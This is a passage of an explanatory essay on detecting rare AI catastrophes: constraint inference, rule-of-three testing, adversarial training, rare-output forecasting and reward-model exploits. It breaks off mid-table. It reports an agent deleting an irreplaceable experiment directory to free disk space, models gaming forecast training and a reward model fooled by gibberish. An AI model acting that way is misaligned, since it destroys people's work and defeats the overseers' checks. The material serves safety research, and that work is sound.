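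Refusals, like raters' choices between two replies, reveal little about how bad the worse option is. With β = 1, a hidden penalty of 100 makes the 50 refusals only 1.4 times as likely as a penalty of 10 does. A learner can conclude that the shortcut is worse than it looks, but not that it is catastrophic.

In the table with one bad cell, situation 412 offers a thousand actions, all equally good except action 90. Suppose people know to avoid that action. If it were harmless, they would choose it about once in a thousand visits, so 50 visits without it favor avoidance over chance by a factor of only 1.05. The factor reaches 20 after about 3,000 visits, but by then about 50 harmless actions will also have gone unchosen by chance. That number falls to one after about 7,000 visits.

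### Inferring prohibitions from detours

*Inverse constraint learning* applies this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows how the environment works and what the demonstrators are trying to achieve. The learner then looks for the prohibitions that best explain their behaviour:

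1. It uses the noisy-choice model to calculate which routes people would probably take if nothing were forbidden.
2. For each place, action or feature that no demonstration includes, it calculates what share of those expected routes would include it.
3. It forbids the one with the largest share, because this removes the most routes that people were expected to take but didn't.
4. It recalculates and repeats, stopping when another prohibition would barely improve the fit.

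The algorithm would forbid the couriers' shortcut first, because doing so removes 99.3% of the expected trips. It would probably stop before forbidding the basement, which removes almost none. The stopping rule is essential because, without it, the best explanation of any set of demonstrations is that everything not demonstrated is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations of getting from the bottom left corner of a 9-by-9 grid to the bottom right. It found most of the true prohibitions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the bottom right would want to make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, and it wrongly marked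 three others.

False alarms are common when demonstrations are few. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, used 20 simulated demonstrations from two kinds of walkers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. Over 50 repetitions, their algorithm found an average of 96% of the forbidden squares, and 87% of the squares it marked as forbidden really were. The false alarms were squares that neither kind of walker had visited.

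Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) state the underlying logic as a lemma in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. If an expert has found the best permitted course of action, any alternative that would have earned more reward must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. Their method uses safe demonstrations to learn how the environment responds to actions, then simulates small variations on what the expert did. It treats the variations that earn more reward as examples of unsafe behaviour, so nobody has to do anything dangerous to produce those examples.

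In four simulated mazes, the region that the method marked as unsafe had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method scored 0.43 despite also having data from runs that could break the constraints. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one. But even in the best case, robots trained with it still broke the constraint on several of every 1,000 steps, which would be far too often if each violation were a catastrophe. The lemma also assumes a perfect expert. If a real expert has overlooked a better option, the method will treat that option as forbidden.

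Medical records provide a test with real decisions. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, inferred constraints from hospital records of sepsis treatment. They trained a model to imitate the doctors, asked it for treatment sequences with very high rewards, and treated the results as likely violations. They then looked at recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doses are usually between 0.1 and 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and those above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality:

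| | Doctors | Standard learner without constraints | Learner with inferred constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% |
| Dose changed by more than 0.75 between time steps | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% |

The inferred constraints eliminated the dangerous doses, but the constrained learner never recommended a dose above 0.11. Doctors sometimes gave far more, perhaps because some patients needed it. The researchers only compared the learner's recommendations with past records, so the results don't show whether it would save lives.

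### A prohibition fits the people who taught it

Demonstrators also avoid situations from which they could no longer prevent a disaster. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under idealized conditions, inverse constraint learning identifies all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failure itself. Planning widens the set of states to avoid in the same way. A learner that watches drivers who need 75 metres to stop from full speed will therefore learn to stay at least that far from a wall at that speed.

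The size of the wider region depends on the demonstrators' abilities. A truck that brakes half as hard as their cars needs 150 metres to stop. If its controller uses the constraint learned from the cars, it will treat 100 metres as safe even though a crash is already unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues warn against transferring learned constraints between systems that move differently.

### What is still intact

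A learner may be able to infer what people avoid without watching them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on 5% of walks across the room. After 100 walks, it would have only a 0.6% chance of being intact, but if people take care, it would almost certainly survive. Finding it intact therefore favours the idea that people care about it by about 170 to 1. Similarly, a company database that has survived years of routine deletions is evidence that people care about keeping it.

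The algorithm imagines an earlier state of the world and a person, Alice, who has acted in it for a certain number of steps. For each possible set of preferences, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have led to the present state:

P(present state | preferences) = sum of P(history | preferences) over all histories that end in the present state

The method looks for the preferences that make the present state most probable, then combines them with the robot's instructions. In a simulated room, the robot had to reach a door, and its instructions didn't mention the vase on the way. It inferred that Alice didn't want broken vases and walked around it. In another test, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and used the remaining battery when the train needed it. The method therefore doesn't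 simply infer a preference for leaving everything alone.

The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot then couldn't learn anything about her preferences from the intact vase, and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it spared the vase, but only because it also considered routes that would have given her a chance to break it, when in fact she never had one.

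The researchers give oxygen in the atmosphere as a more serious case. People need it but did nothing to put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. The same goes for any condition that people depend on but have never had to protect.

These tests used small artificial worlds whose rules the robot knew. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the known rules with learned models and recovered fairly good behaviour in simulated robots from a few observed states. It concludes that information from observed states can't completely replace direct feedback about rewards.

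### Other reasons for leaving something alone

The enormous numbers in the couriers' table come from comparing a hidden danger only with chance. But the couriers may always take the route they learned in their first week, not know that the yard has a second gate, or lack the key to it. In any of these cases, they would avoid the shortcut 50 times out of 50, just as they would if it were deadly.

Suppose that before watching the couriers, we give a 1% probability to a hidden danger, 10% to habit, ignorance or inability, and 89% to a harmless shortcut that the couriers consider on every trip. With β = 1, the 50 refusals rule out the harmless shortcut. The probability of danger rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%, and the probability of habit, ignorance or inability rises to about 91%. Watching another thousand trips wouldn't change these figures, because the couriers would avoid the shortcut under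 either explanation.

Inability is the easiest of these to handle, because a learner can sometimes find out what people were able to do. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) makes the options a person could actually choose from part of the inference. A learner that assumes people could have done anything will mistake their limitations for preferences.

The learner may also be wrong about what people want. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so most methods assume the rewards are known. If the couriers enjoy the view along the usual route, the shortcut was never worth 5 more to them, and the view is enough to explain why they refused it.

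It would be simplest to ask the couriers why they avoid the gate, but better-chosen tasks can also settle some of these questions. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects tasks that lead demonstrators close to the suspected limits, so their routes reveal more about where those limits are. Someone could likewise show the couriers the gate, give them the key, and offer a large bonus for speed. If they still refuse to go through it, habit and ignorance become much less plausible explanations.

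People's behavior can also fail to reveal a danger they don't know about, because they will take the dangerous action, and it may go well many times before it goes badly. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can learn a prohibition only if every demonstration respects it, so if one careless courier crosses the yard unharmed, the algorithm will treat the shortcut as permitted. Hosts who have served peanut sauce to hundreds of guests without asking about allergies would teach a learner that asking is unnecessary.

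None of these methods helps with actions that only an AI system can take. A person can't send ten million personal messages in an hour or change the settings of every power station in a country at once, so nobody has had the opportunity to refuse. Without any refusals, the noisy-choice model leaves the probability of a hidden danger unchanged. A learner could forbid everything that people have never done, but this would also rule out every harmless action that only an AI system can take.

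## Searching for catastrophes and forecasting them from near failures

Developers can study actions that only an AI system can take by putting the system in a test environment where it could take them and watching what it does. This may let them deliberately produce evidence of a catastrophe before anything irreversible happens.

### What a run of clean tests shows

The simplest test is to run the system many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

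Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, and warns that seeing no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. Seeing none also means less if the researchers didn't look thoroughly for harm. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels.

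In the table with one bad cell, the 50,000 judgments the learner sees are usually all 1. The rule then gives an upper limit of 3/50,000 on the fraction of bad cells, so there could be as many as 60 among the million. This limit applies to the whole table and doesn't indicate where the bad cells are.

The rule also shows why ordinary testing can't rule out rare catastrophes. If a system will make *N* decisions in use, the chance of at least one failure is about *Np* when *Np* is small. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 1%, testers need about 300*N* trials without a failure, under the same conditions as in real use.

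### Searching instead of sampling

Random tests mostly cover harmless situations. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model of learning with catastrophes in which developers search for the dangerous ones. The model needs an *oracle*, which could be a person, to read a transcript of what an agent observed and did and judge whether the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. The transcript can be hypothetical, so the oracle can label catastrophes that haven't happened. In real use there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

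Before each real episode, the developers do the following:

1. They run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophe, they add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and start again.
3. Once a full search finds nothing, they let the agent act for real.

The process eventually ends because every catastrophe it finds becomes a training example, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of examples to learn a policy that avoids catastrophes.

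This works very well on the table with one bad cell. If the agent always takes the same action in a given situation, the developers need to check only 1,000 cells, one per situation, because the other 999,000 contain actions that the agent would not take. If it would take action 90 in situation 412, the oracle flags the mistake and the developers retrain the agent. A second pass of 1,000 checks then finds nothing wrong. Checking the agent's own choices is certain to catch the mistake, whereas judging 50,000 random cells would miss the bad cell 95% of the time.

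Most agents face long sequences of events, and there are too many possible sequences to check one by one. If the environment can present either of two observations at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

*Adversarial training* replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a person or program that tries to construct situations in which the agent fails. The developers add each failure to the agent's training data and reward the adversary for finding it. They stop after the adversary has made some fixed number of unsuccessful attempts in a row. They hope that the real world contains no trap that the adversary couldn't have found.

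A capable system might also do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human oracle. Christiano answers that the oracle would have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent. But competence isn't enough if the oracle lacks a crucial fact. An oracle who doesn't know that the server runs a hospital ward's alarms will approve restarting it, however long the search goes on.

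### How much a good guess is worth

An analysis based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, another alignment researcher, shows how many tests a learner can save if it has some idea of where catastrophes lie. The learner tests *K* policies on random examples and then picks one to use. Catastrophes during the testing phase do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or because overseers merely evaluate them. At least one of the policies never causes a catastrophe. The payoff of a policy on an example is

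payoff = reward − (risk of catastrophe) / τ

where the reward lies between 0 and *b*, and τ is the risk tolerance. With τ = 0.001, a certain catastrophe costs 1,000. The learner wants, with probability at least 1 − δ, to pick a policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best. Leaving out constants, a standard method needs this many tests:

*K* (*b* + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

The number grows with the square of the range of possible payoffs, because a rare loss of 1,000 makes averages very unstable. A learner with a guess about where each policy fails can draw examples from that guess instead. It then sees dangerous examples often and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. The number of tests becomes

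*K* (*b* + *a*(ε + *b*))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

where *a* measures the quality of the guess. If some example accounts for 10% of a policy's catastrophes, the guess must give it a probability of at least 10%/*a*. The tolerance τ has dropped out, because the learner can cap the penalty for any example at *a*(ε + *b*). The cap never makes a dangerous policy look acceptable, since a policy whose penalties reach it already scores more than ε below the safe policy.

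With *b* = 1, τ = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and *a* = 2, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 98,000:

| | Squared factor | Tests for ten policies with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a guess | (1 + 1,000)² = 1,002,001 | 3 billion |
| With a guess | (1 + 2.2)² = 10.24 | 31,000 |

This comparison overstates the benefit of the guess. One commenter on the analysis suggested that the learner could avoid the quadratic dependence on 1/τ by testing each policy repeatedly, since the goal is a policy that never fails. A failure rate of 0.0001 produces an average loss of 0.1, which equals ε. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate, so ten policies need 300,000 tests. Compared with this approach, the guess reduces the testing needed by a factor of about ten.

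A guess with *a* = 2 is also extremely good. If every example either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, a dangerous policy must fail on at least half of the examples drawn from the guess. Five tests without a catastrophe would then be enough to clear a policy with 97% confidence, so most of the difficulty is in producing the guess.

A learner without such knowledge might guess that all 1,000 situations are equally dangerous. For a policy that fails only in situation 412, this guess gives *a* = 1,000 and a squared factor of 1.2 million, which is slightly worse than having no guess. If the guess gives situation 412 a probability of zero, no finite *a* is large enough, and the search never finds the catastrophe.

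A follow-up analysis drops the separate testing phase. An adversary picks the examples, and at each step the learner either explores harmlessly or acts for real. Over *T* steps, the number of exploratory steps grows like *T*^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million steps, and again doesn't depend on τ. But the learner needs risk estimates that are never too low and whose sum is not much too high, so it must still start with a fair idea of where the danger is.

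### People as adversaries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried adversarial training on language models in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Their system added one sentence to short stories, and they treated any continuation in which a character was injured as a catastrophe. A classifier estimated the probability of an injury in each continuation and rejected those above about 0.2%.

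"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" retrained a classifier, meant to flag passages in which someone is injured, on such passages that it had wrongly rated as safe. These came from three rounds of attack. In the first, hired writers invented passages by hand. In the second, a language model paraphrased them. In the third, the writers used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. After training on all these examples, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

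Ordinary performance didn't change measurably. In a random sample of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. The sample was too small to detect an improvement at such low rates. Even if the final classifier had missed none, the result would have shown only, by the rule of three, that it probably misses fewer than one in 800 such passages. Ziegler and colleagues say the field needs better ways to measure very low failure rates.

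The team later said that its first account of the project had been too positive. One researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation that included a graphic death. The classifier gave this continuation a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The hired writers had mostly submitted borderline cases, such as indirect references to an earlier injury, so the classifier had been trained on few blatant ones. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks, which would make it look more robust against the same writers without protecting it against anything else.

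In the bandit analysis's terms, the writers' habits were the guess, and that guess gave little weight to some of the worst failures.

### Estimating the rate of failures too rare to sample

When an adversary finds a failure, developers learn that it exists but not how often it will happen. They can estimate the rate with *importance sampling*. Suppose situation 412 comes up once in 1,000 decisions. Testers can present it half the time instead and count each failure there as 1/500 of a failure, because they have made the situation 500 times as common. On average, this gives the correct failure rate with far fewer tests.

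Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well such methods work. They gave small language models random inputs and asked how often a model would produce a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran about 4 billion inputs to establish the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the rare token, gave the best estimates.

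Because a search-based estimate depends on the search succeeding, Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need any examples of the rare output. It records a model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counts how many of these artificial combinations would produce the rare token. This turns 65,536 records into about 4 billion combinations. Like the low-rank learner that predicted a value of −100 from stakes and destructiveness, the method infers an unseen combination from parts that have occurred separately.

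The method was less accurate than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton think the approach is promising for failures that nobody can find. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work out which input gives a chosen output. The probability of any particular output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling this amounts to adversarial training, but with extrapolation they could train against failures that no adversary has found.

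These experiments covered only single tokens and artificial inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, on the same test problems, the search methods often find no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimate their probability as zero. The method that recombines activations avoids this but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. That method scored better than Parulekar and Liu's own, less biased method when they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, which is probably the right way to score forecasts of catastrophes.

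### Climbing towards a failure

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score for how close each trial comes to failure. Testers keep the closest tenth of the trials, generate variations that come at least as close to failure, keep the closest tenth of those, and so on. If it takes eight rounds to reach an actual failure, its probability is about 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. With 1,000 trials per round, this takes about 8,000 trials, whereas random testing would need an average of 100 million to produce one failure.

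Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the idea to complete responses from twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for responses that waste computing power by running far too long and, in the ten open models, for responses that repeat themselves. They could estimate the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't show how often users would encounter the problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies the idea within a response, sampling more from partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

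Length is an ideal score for this purpose because every 10,000-word response passes through 5,000 words on the way. The table with one bad cell has no such intermediate stages. All its other cells are worth 1, so no trial that misses the bad cell comes closer to failure than any other, and a search has no rising score to follow.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

A test that counts only failures discards information about how close the successes came to failing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question. So most of the questions it seemed to handle safely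 had a small chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues could estimate these chances with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and reweighting the results.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It works as follows:

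1. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific response, they can calculate *p* directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token.
2. They convert *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *A* − *B*ψ.
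4. They extend the line to find the score that one query in a million, say, would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The line has a simple meaning. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that a test has 1,000 queries, that one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and that one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast keeps shrinking it by a third:

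| How rare the query is | Probability that it causes a failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

If the testers had collected one response per query, they would almost certainly have seen no failures, and the rule of three would have given them an upper limit of 0.3% on the average failure rate. The forecast instead predicts that the worst query in a deployment of a million will cause a failure about one time in 15.

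Jones and colleagues tested the method on models' willingness to give out dangerous information and on their choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. For dangerous information, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The remaining errors arise partly because the line is fitted to only ten scores, so it can shift considerably from one test set to the next.

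The researchers always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They point out that real adversaries adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it, and they leave the effects of these changes to later work.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Suppose the forecast in the table is correct for ordinary queries, but one query in 100,000 is of a different kind and causes a failure 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the forecast for a million queries is still 6.5%, even though about ten of them will be of this kind, each with a 90% chance of causing a failure.

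Such errors occur in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

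A forecast's error has several sources. One is random noise, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. Another is that the true relationship may be curved. The forecast is too low if extreme scores become rare more slowly than the line assumes, and too high if they become rare faster. Leaving a kind of input out of the test can only make the forecast too low, and better fitting cannot remove this error. A model may score low on every common input whether or not it scores high on the rare ones, and then no forecaster can predict the rare scores from the common ones alone. For the same reason, no learner could find the bad cell from judgments of unrelated cells.

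Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the worst scores in the deployment from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could also reduce the error by becoming riskier on the test inputs, which would raise the forecast to match the worst cases. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a score.

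They tested this in two artificial settings that they built to make the original forecast fail:

- A language model had to keep a password secret. A few prompts in every thousand were unusually effective attacks, and a test set usually contained none of them. Training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, whereas training the model simply to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6.
- An agent had to cross a grid, and about one layout in 700 contained many traps. Training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward.

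Training also reduced the worst risk in both settings. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

The method's large collection of training inputs must include the rare kind, since otherwise the simulated deployments won't contain it and training will have no error to correct. The method can therefore help a developer who already knows about a rare danger and wants small tests to forecast it reliably later, but it can't reveal a danger that is absent from all the data. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password after the part of the response that the score measures. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer responses. The original model had leaked the password in 388 of 8,064, and the trained one leaked it in none.

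### Gradual behaviour around an abrupt loss

All methods that climb or extrapolate towards a failure need *graded precursors*, meaning cases that come progressively closer to it. A bounded slope guarantees such cases around any region of very low value, but tests must land close enough to detect them. Jones and colleagues, however, forecast how likely a model is to do something, not how bad it would be, and the two can change at very different rates.

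A command that deletes a company's live database is an isolated catastrophe if it is worth −100 and every similar command is worth 1, but the agent's probability of issuing it may still vary gradually across situations. The probability might be one in a billion in routine work, one in a million when the disk is nearly full, and one in a thousand when the agent also has an urgent deadline and a confusing folder name. Testers could measure these probabilities in a few thousand staged situations and use them to forecast the highest probability among millions of situations, even if the agent never issued the command during testing.

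To do this, the testers have to know which command to watch for. They can forecast from gradual changes in the agent's behaviour, where a value learner would need gradual changes in value, but only for catastrophes that somebody can already describe. If the agent estimates that the command is harmless, the testers have to know that it isn't. And if a single unusual instruction raises the probability that the agent uses the command from one in a billion to near certainty, the behaviour is as isolated as the loss, and a forecast from ordinary situations will miss it.

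## What experiments show about reward models at their extremes

According to step 5 of the argument, a learner assigns an ordinary value to an unseen catastrophe. Researchers have searched many reward models for badly wrong scores, but most were looking for a different error.

A *false peak* is a worthless or harmful action that the model rates above good ones. A *missed pit* is a terrible action that the model gives an ordinary score. In the table with one bad cell, action 90 is a missed pit because the learner estimates its value at 1. A useless action rated at 50 would be a false peak.

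### Why optimization finds false peaks

Suppose a thousand actions are all worth 1, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 4.2, and an agent that maximizes its estimates will take that action every time. With a million actions, the highest estimate will be about 5.9, though the action is still worth only 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that for errors like these, the chosen action is overestimated on average by at most √(2 ln *K*) standard deviations, where *K* is the number of candidates. So a wider search leads to larger overestimates, though they grow slowly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often lowers true performance.

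A missed pit doesn't attract the agent in this way. Action 90 is no more likely than any other action to have the highest estimate, so the agent takes it only by accident, unless it happens to help with the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as a success. Deleting a large directory frees up space, so the agent had a reason to do it even if it had not overestimated the benefit.

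The two errors also need different tests. Researchers can find a false peak by searching for the highest-scoring actions and examining them. A missed pit has an unremarkable score, so they must already know from another source that the action is terrible. This is probably why false peaks have been studied much more.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the *base model*, which is the chatbot before this training:

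average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the base model, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It is 0 if the policy has not changed. For scale, always using the highest-scoring of 64 answers from the base model produces a divergence of at most 3.2, according to a formula in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023).

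The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Suppose the base model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average. Then for any target, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and a divergence below the limit.

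The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Pick a high threshold *t* and a number *c*.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above *t* to *c*/*t*, and make all other outputs slightly less likely to compensate.
3. Since the favoured outputs earn more than *t*, the average reward rises by about *c* or more.
4. The divergence is roughly (*c*/*t*) × ln[(*c*/*t*) / (the base model's chance of exceeding *t*)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* increases.

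The table shows the divergence for *c* = 10 when the base model's chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e^(−*t*) (a light tail).

| Threshold *t* | How often the new policy exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

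With the light tail, gaining 10 points requires a divergence of at least 7.6. Kwa and colleagues proved in general that a small divergence allows only a small gain when the tail is light.

The result carries over to language models because each new token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy can imitate the base model almost always and very occasionally write something with an enormous score. If that score comes from an error in the reward model, and true value is light-tailed, the measured reward can rise without limit while the true value gets no better than the base model's. The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title refers only to this outcome.

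But the mathematics applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including losses. If the losses from the base model's outputs follow the 1/*t*³ tail, a policy with a divergence of 0.00003 from the base model can have an average loss at least 10 points higher. Staying close to the base model therefore doesn't guarantee safety from catastrophic actions that the reward model misses either.

### When the errors are light-tailed

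Kwa and colleagues also proved that the true value of the best policy rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty, under certain conditions. The learned reward must equal true value plus an independent error, value and error must both be light-tailed, and true value must have no upper limit. For instance, if value and error are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of an unusually high score comes from true value.

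The paper finds the same contrast for a system that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than true value, a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error. Raising the threshold then brings average true value back to what it would be without selection. If the errors' tails are lighter than exponential, raising the threshold keeps increasing average true value.

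This result depends on the errors being independent of true value. Suppose that a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly right but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. These errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, but the highest scores all go to mediocre answers, so raising the threshold still selects mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice. Earlier experiments had found that strong optimization makes true performance worse, and dependence between error and value could explain this even if the errors are light-tailed.

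The heavy-tail theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

### How heavy the tails are

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The small model's scores were close to a normal distribution. Starling's were more spread out at the top than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and were consistent with either kind of tail. The researchers then used Starling to score 16,000 pieces of text written by the chatbot Llama 2, which is the more relevant test because the theorem is about rewards for the base model's own outputs. These scores were close to normal.

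Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence from Llama of 13.35, but its average reward would be only 0.0257 higher. With the same divergence, a policy could write only answers that score in the top 1 in 630,000. The theorem's bad policies require rewards that are huge relative to how unlikely the text is, and this search found modest rewards for extremely unlikely text.

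These results suggest light tails, at least for these two models. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a much higher peak.

A light-tailed learned reward doesn't show that true harm is light-tailed. In the table with one bad cell, the learner's estimates are all 1, so they have no tail, but the true values include −100. A smooth reward model could produce a normal distribution of scores because it misses isolated catastrophes. The measurements also concern unusually high scores, whereas a catastrophe that the model recognized would score very low.

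For the same reason, forcing the reward to be light-tailed isn't always safe. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem in their theorem, but they give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Searches for extreme scores

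Newer searches have found much higher peaks. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to find high-scoring text without requiring the text to make sense. Their main target was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models. Its average scores were:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
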